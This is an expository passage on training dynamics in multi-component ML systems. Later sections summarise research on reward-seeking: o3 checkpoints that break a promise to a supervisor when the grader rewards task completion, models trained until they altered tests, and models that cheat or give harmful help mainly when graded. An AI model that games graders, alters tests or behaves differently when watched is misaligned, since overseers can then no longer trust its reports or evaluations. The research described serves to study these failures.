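Designers who replace a component can also retrain the components that depend on it, so that they fit its new outputs. A better component often improves the ones downstream, but Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) show in *Fixes That Fail* that a system can get worse even after retraining. They call it a *self-defeating improvement* when an upstream model becomes more accurate by its own measure but a downstream model retrained on its outputs becomes less accurate.

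In their simplest example, the upstream model predicts a position for each item, and the downstream model is a linear classifier, which separates two classes with a straight line. A better upstream model places the items closer to their true positions. But no straight line separates the two classes at their true positions, while one could nearly separate them at the old, mistaken positions.

The loss is easy to calculate for items on a number line. Suppose a quarter of the items are red and belong at −1, half are green and belong at 0, and a quarter are red and belong at +1. The downstream model separates the colours with a single cut-off. The old upstream model wrongly puts all the red items at +1, so a cut-off at ½ classifies every item correctly. The new upstream model puts every item in the right place, but then no single cut-off gets more than 75% right. Retraining the downstream model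 can't help, because it is still limited to one cut-off. A more flexible model could use the correct positions, but might need more training examples than are available.

Replacing one of two upstream models can also remove information that was available only from the two together. The table shows four equally common kinds of input to a system that has to answer yes or no.

| Input | Right answer | First model | Second model | Improved first model |
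|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No | No |
| C | No | No | Yes | No |
| D | No | Yes | No | No |

Improving one model can make the whole system less accurate. In one example with four inputs, two upstream models are each right half the time, but the downstream model can be right every time by answering "yes" when they agree and "no" when they differ. If the first model improves to three correct answers out of four, the downstream model receives the same pair of outputs for two inputs that need different answers, and the system's accuracy falls from 100% to 75%. Wu and colleagues describe two such cases, one in which the upstream errors used to cancel out and one in which the improved model duplicates its neighbour.

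They also found self-defeating improvements in a realistic system that detects cars and pedestrians with two cameras. An upstream model estimates *disparity*, the shift in an object's position between the two images, and the system converts this into distance. They replaced a model trained to minimise errors in distance with one trained to minimise errors in disparity, which lowered the average disparity error from 1.28 to 1.21. Then they retrained two kinds of detector. The scores are average precision in three dimensions, which is higher when a detector finds more objects and raises fewer false alarms.

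| Detection task | Detector | Original upstream model | Improved upstream model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Point-RCNN | 39.9 | 38.8 |
| Cars | Frustum PointNet | 33.6 | 32.8 |
| Pedestrians | Point-RCNN | 34.4 | 27.6 |
| Pedestrians | Frustum PointNet | 43.0 | 43.1 |
| Pedestrians, trained on nearby ones only | Point-RCNN | 30.5 | 34.2 |
| Pedestrians, trained on nearby ones only | Frustum PointNet | 44.1 | 46.1 |

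The drop for cars is small, but it occurred with both detectors, and again when Wu and colleagues scored the results from a bird's-eye view. The likely cause is that distance is inversely proportional to disparity. If a disparity of 50 pixels means a distance of 8 metres, an error of one pixel changes the estimate by less than 20 centimetres. At 80 metres the disparity is only 5 pixels, and the same error can change the estimate by 20 metres. The new model was more accurate within 20 metres and less accurate further away, where most of the cars were.

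The result for pedestrians needs a different explanation, because the test counted only those within 20 metres, where the new model was better. The detectors also trained on distant pedestrians, whose shapes had become noisier, and this seems to have harmed what Point-RCNN learned about nearby ones. When Wu and colleagues removed the distant pedestrians from the training data, the better upstream model helped both detectors. Even so, Point-RCNN scored 34.2, about the same as the 34.4 it had reached with the old model and all the data.

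Joint training would use the detectors' errors to correct the disparity model directly. Wu and colleagues point out that this is often impractical, since an outside company may own one of the models, or hundreds of other models may depend on it. The downstream tasks can also have different requirements. In this system, the car detector needs accuracy at long range and the pedestrian detector needs it close by, so designers would still have to decide how much weight to give each detector's errors.

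## Incentives from outer selection and from data the system produces

In the systems described so far, each component's own loss or reward determined how its weights changed. Many training programs add an outer loop that compares several copies of a learner and keeps the best. This selection may depend on effects that the learner's own loss ignores, and can then favour behaviour that the loss discourages.

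Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied learners whose behaviour can change the distribution of their future inputs, an effect they call *auto-induced distributional shift*. For example, a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by making better predictions or by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. The shift isn't always harmful, since a good collision alarm changes its own data by preventing crashes.

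A recommender trained only on immediate accuracy should not learn to drive readers away, because the benefit of doing so comes later. The incentive exists but is *hidden* from the learning algorithm. Krueger and colleagues asked whether an outer loop could reveal it.

### Copying the best performers

Their main outer loop was population-based training, which engineers use to find good settings for a learner:

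1. Train several learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, for a fixed number of steps called the interval.
2. Score every learner.
3. Overwrite the weights and settings of the worst 20% with copies from the best 20%.
4. Randomly change the settings of all the learners, such as their learning rates, and return to step 1.

Because step 3 copies weights as well as settings, the outer loop selects among behaviours directly.

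The test was a game in which a learner cooperates or defects in each round. Its reward depends on both its current choice and its choice in the previous round.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current round's reward by ½ and lowers the next round's by 1. The learners used a policy gradient that counted only the current reward, so they should have learned to defect, which is the intended behaviour in this test. A learner fails if it cooperates, because that means it has picked up an incentive to influence its own future.

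Suppose a learner cooperates with probability c in every round. Its average reward is

c − c/2 − ½

where the first term comes from its previous action and the second from its current one. The policy gradient takes the previous action as given, so it sees a slope of −½ and lowers c. The outer loop compares whole learners, for which both terms change together, so the slope is +½. A steady cooperator scores 0 and a steady defector −½, and the program copies the cooperator.

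The learners almost always passed without the outer loop of population-based training, but often failed with it when the population was large and the interval short. A large population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, and a short interval lets the program copy that learner before the learner's own training turns it into a defector.

Selection can preserve cooperation even if it happens every round, as an example adapted from Krueger and colleagues shows. Five learners cooperate until one starts to defect. It earns ½ while the others earn 0, so the program copies it over one of them. In the next round, the original defector earns −½ because its earlier defection lowers its payoff. The copy also earns −½ a round later, and the program starts replacing both with cooperators.

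The result also holds without games or rewards. In a second test, learners predicted two random quantities that both averaged zero. Predicting more than 0.5 for one removed the randomness of the other in the next step. This false prediction adds at least 0.25 to the squared error, but if the other quantity has a variance of 1, it reduces the next step's squared error by 1. Ordinary gradient descent kept the predictions near zero, while large populations with an outer loop often learned the false prediction.

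An outer loop isn't strictly necessary either. Krueger and colleagues found that Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, although it counted only immediate rewards. A learner that usually repeats its last action will mostly cooperate after it has just cooperated, which makes cooperation look better than it is. This happened only when the learner was given a particular starting memory and a cooperative first state. With an ordinary start, it always defected.

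### A recommender that changes its audience

The recommender experiment simulated ten types of user and ten types of article. The recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict which article a user would click. When it showed a user an article at the top of the page, users of that type became more interested in similar articles. They also became more likely to return, in proportion to their interest in the article.

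Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with 20 recommenders each, with and without an outer loop that copied the most accurate ones every ten steps. With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster and further, users' interests changed faster and more, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually contained only one type of user.

More accurate recommenders might change their audience more as a side effect, so the researchers compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Those with the outer loop still caused more change above 60% accuracy but less below it, perhaps because weak recommenders could not exploit the incentive. The simulation was built so that every recommender changes its audience, and the outer loop's effect also required the mix of users to change faster than their interests. The results are evidence that selection can increase the change in a recommender's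 audience, but not that it does so on real platforms.

The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, moves every learner to a different copy of the environment at each step. In the game, a learner's reward then depends on how often the previous occupant cooperated, c′, rather than on its own past:

c′ − c/2 − ½

With swapping, cooperating benefits only the next occupant, so the outer loop no longer selects for it. Cooperation fell almost to its level without an outer loop, although it still reached 20% in some runs with ten learners and an interval of one round.

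Swapping environments failed in the recommender experiment. The audience changed about as much as it did without swapping, and recommenders without an outer loop learned more slowly. The copies of the environment had become different from one another, so swapping moved a recommender that suited one audience to another with different tastes. Swapping also requires several separate environments, which a company with one pool of users may not have.

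### Traits that spread along with success

Outer selection is common outside population-based training. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) gives the example of a customer who offers the next job to the AI instance that completed the last one. Designers do something similar when they keep a changed component only if the whole system's score improves, as in Optimas. This favours any component that raises the score, even if it does so by making the test cases easier.

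A trait can spread under selection even if nobody rewards it. The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, describes this. If copies inherit a trait unchanged, then

change in the trait's average = covariance of trait and success / average success

Suppose half of a population has some trait, and those with it succeed 60% of the time while the others succeed 40% of the time. The covariance between the trait and success is 0.05, and the average success rate is 0.5. If members are then copied in proportion to their success, the trait's share rises by 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1, from 50% to 60%. The calculation is the same whether the trait causes success or is only correlated with it.

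*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applied the equation to GRPO, which selects among sampled outputs rather than among copies of a learner. In an artificial task, the reward depended on the quality of an action, and a separate trait was only correlated with that quality. The equation closely matched the trait's spread over repeated updates. A trait that appeared in no output could not spread, however strongly it would have correlated with the reward.

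### Opponents as a source of training problems

Selection favours a learner that makes its own inputs easier, but in competitive training each agent's opponents have an incentive to make its inputs harder. The moving targets that disrupt cooperative teams then drive learning.

If an agent wins with probability w, and a win earns 1 and a loss 0, the variance of its reward is w(1 − w), which is largest at w = ½. An opponent that always wins or always loses provides almost no training signal, for the same reason that GRPO learns nothing from a prompt whose answers all get the same score. Opponents that improve at a similar pace to the agent keep w near ½, so designers do not have to write a curriculum of increasingly difficult tasks.

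In OpenAI's *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Interaction* (2019), for example, simulated agents played hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. The hiders received a reward when all of them were out of sight and a penalty when a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers' rewards were the reverse. The agents received no direct reward for using the boxes or ramps.

At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. Over hundreds of millions of rounds, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, and the seekers learned to use a ramp to climb over the walls. The hiders then learned to lock the ramps out of reach. The seekers responded by climbing onto a box and riding it to the shelter, which worked because the simulator let agents move a box while standing on it. Finally, the hiders learned to lock all the boxes before building.

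All the agents used the same weights. Agents with separate weights went through the same six stages but needed more experience, so the builder and climber roles came from the contest, not from how the weights were divided. The skills are less general than they look. When the researchers retrained the agents on five tests of memory and object handling, hide-and-seek practice clearly helped on only three.

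### Ngo's proposals for safer training environments

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued that a simple reward in a complicated environment of this kind can produce abilities and goals that have little to do with the reward. Evolution, for instance, produced people who can play chess, although no ancestor's survival depended on it. Ngo concluded that designers of such systems cannot rely on choosing the right reward and must also shape the experience agents get during training, so that the agents develop the intended goals.

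One of Ngo's proposals is to use specialization to reward obedience. Suppose a strong agent can open any of four doors, and a weaker agent can see which door hides the prize. If they share the reward and the weaker agent names the right door 90% of the time, the strong agent succeeds 90% of the time when it obeys and 25% of the time when it guesses. Training therefore teaches the strong agent to follow instructions, and the hope is that this becomes a general habit.

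Ngo also suggested giving agents a shared permanent record and tasks that need large-scale coordination, which would make cooperation more valuable. Training might begin in a competitive environment, to develop intelligence, and then move to a simpler and safer one. If a powerful system consisted of many cooperating agents, its operators could reduce the number of agents or the communication between them to weaken the system without retraining it.

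Early commentary on these ideas welcomed the direction but objected that no experiments showed them working with existing machine-learning methods, and asked for benchmarks to test them. This objection is serious for the obedience proposal. If the strong agent later gets a sensor that finds the right door 95% of the time, the same reward teaches it to ignore instructions. We cannot tell from the agent's behaviour in the original training whether it has learned to obey or to follow whoever is better informed.

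Zhao and colleagues' path-finding agents learned to depend on each other's output but mostly failed after swapping roles. Dependence learned in one role may therefore not carry over to another, which it would have to do to count as a general habit of obedience.

### Learning a role or pleasing the grader

Any component trained with a reward has a similar ambiguity. A captioner may describe images accurately because it has learned to describe images, or because it has learned to produce whatever its grader rewards. Both kinds of captioner behave identically as long as the grader rewards accurate descriptions. The evidence on this question comes from single language models, not teams.

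Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. To measure it, they trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. The measure is

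grader gap = rate of a style when the grader prefers it − rate when the users prefer it

If a model writes in a style 80% of the time in the first case and 30% in the second, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The grader's preferences must conflict with the users', because a model that learns only what the grader likes may treat that as what users want too.

They applied the method to four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the later checkpoints sided more with the grader, while their choices between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less. The trend was clear on two of the four tests they examined most closely and mixed on the other two.

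Another test, on honesty, required the model to promise a supervisor that it would not use an editing tool it needed for its task. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished.

| Checkpoint | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards honesty |
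|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint looked more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and much less honest otherwise. A test that signals its grading criteria could therefore give a misleading impression of such a model.

The method also picked out two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they altered the tests instead of solving the problems. On one coding style, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

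The upward trend still comes from a single training run. The blog post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may not produce reward-seeking, or the invented documents may not have worked as intended. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret, because their own documents needed many revisions.

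Reinforcement learning can encourage reward-seeking because reasoning about the grader can occur on every kind of task, while a useful trick may apply to only one. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), each batch of GRPO strengthens a behaviour in proportion to the share of outputs that contain it times its average advantage. Suppose a trick appears in 10% of outputs on one kind of task, reasoning about the grader appears in 1% of outputs on every kind, and both bring the same advantage. With five equally common kinds of task, the trick appears in 2% of all outputs and is strengthened twice as much as reasoning about the grader. With 100 kinds, the trick appears in only 0.1% of all outputs, and reasoning about the grader is strengthened ten times as much as the trick.

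*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a mathematical toy model, in which enough variety in training lets reward-seeking become dominant even if it is very rare at the start. If so, training on more varied tasks, which is a common way to make a model's skills more general, could also make reward-seeking more likely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that can help test such arguments by measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The researchers checked it on several training pipelines. Like Højmark and colleagues' work, the framework concerns traits of single models.

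A model might also learn to pursue something other than reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several related motivations are about as plausible as reward-seeking. These motivations can lead to different behaviour. In Krueger and colleagues' game, an agent that wanted the current reward would defect, while one that wanted the program to copy it would cooperate.

Some evidence suggests that models can learn bad habits that appear mainly when they are being graded. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments it could find. The model cheated on benchmarks but behaved normally on requests unrelated to grading. It gave harmful help only when the prompt announced a grade and the grader was clearly visible. In OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that reasoned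 a lot about oversight respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Neither result means that such models are safe.

Some of the newest models rarely cheat openly. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports cheating rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 on a benchmark of 25 scenarios, although several other companies' models had rates above 10%. A low rate does not rule out reward-seeking, because a reward-seeking model will avoid cheating if it predicts that the grader will notice.

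None of this establishes that components in teams seek reward. Gou and colleagues' captioner began to solve problems because solutions earned more reward, and it could have done so without any notion of a grader. A version of Højmark and colleagues' test could distinguish reward-seeking from behaviour that reward merely reinforced. Designers could make one copy of a team's evaluator believe that the grader rewards strict verdicts and another believe that it rewards lenient ones, while still prompting both for accurate verdicts. If the verdicts followed these beliefs, the evaluator would have learned to please the grader rather than to judge the work.
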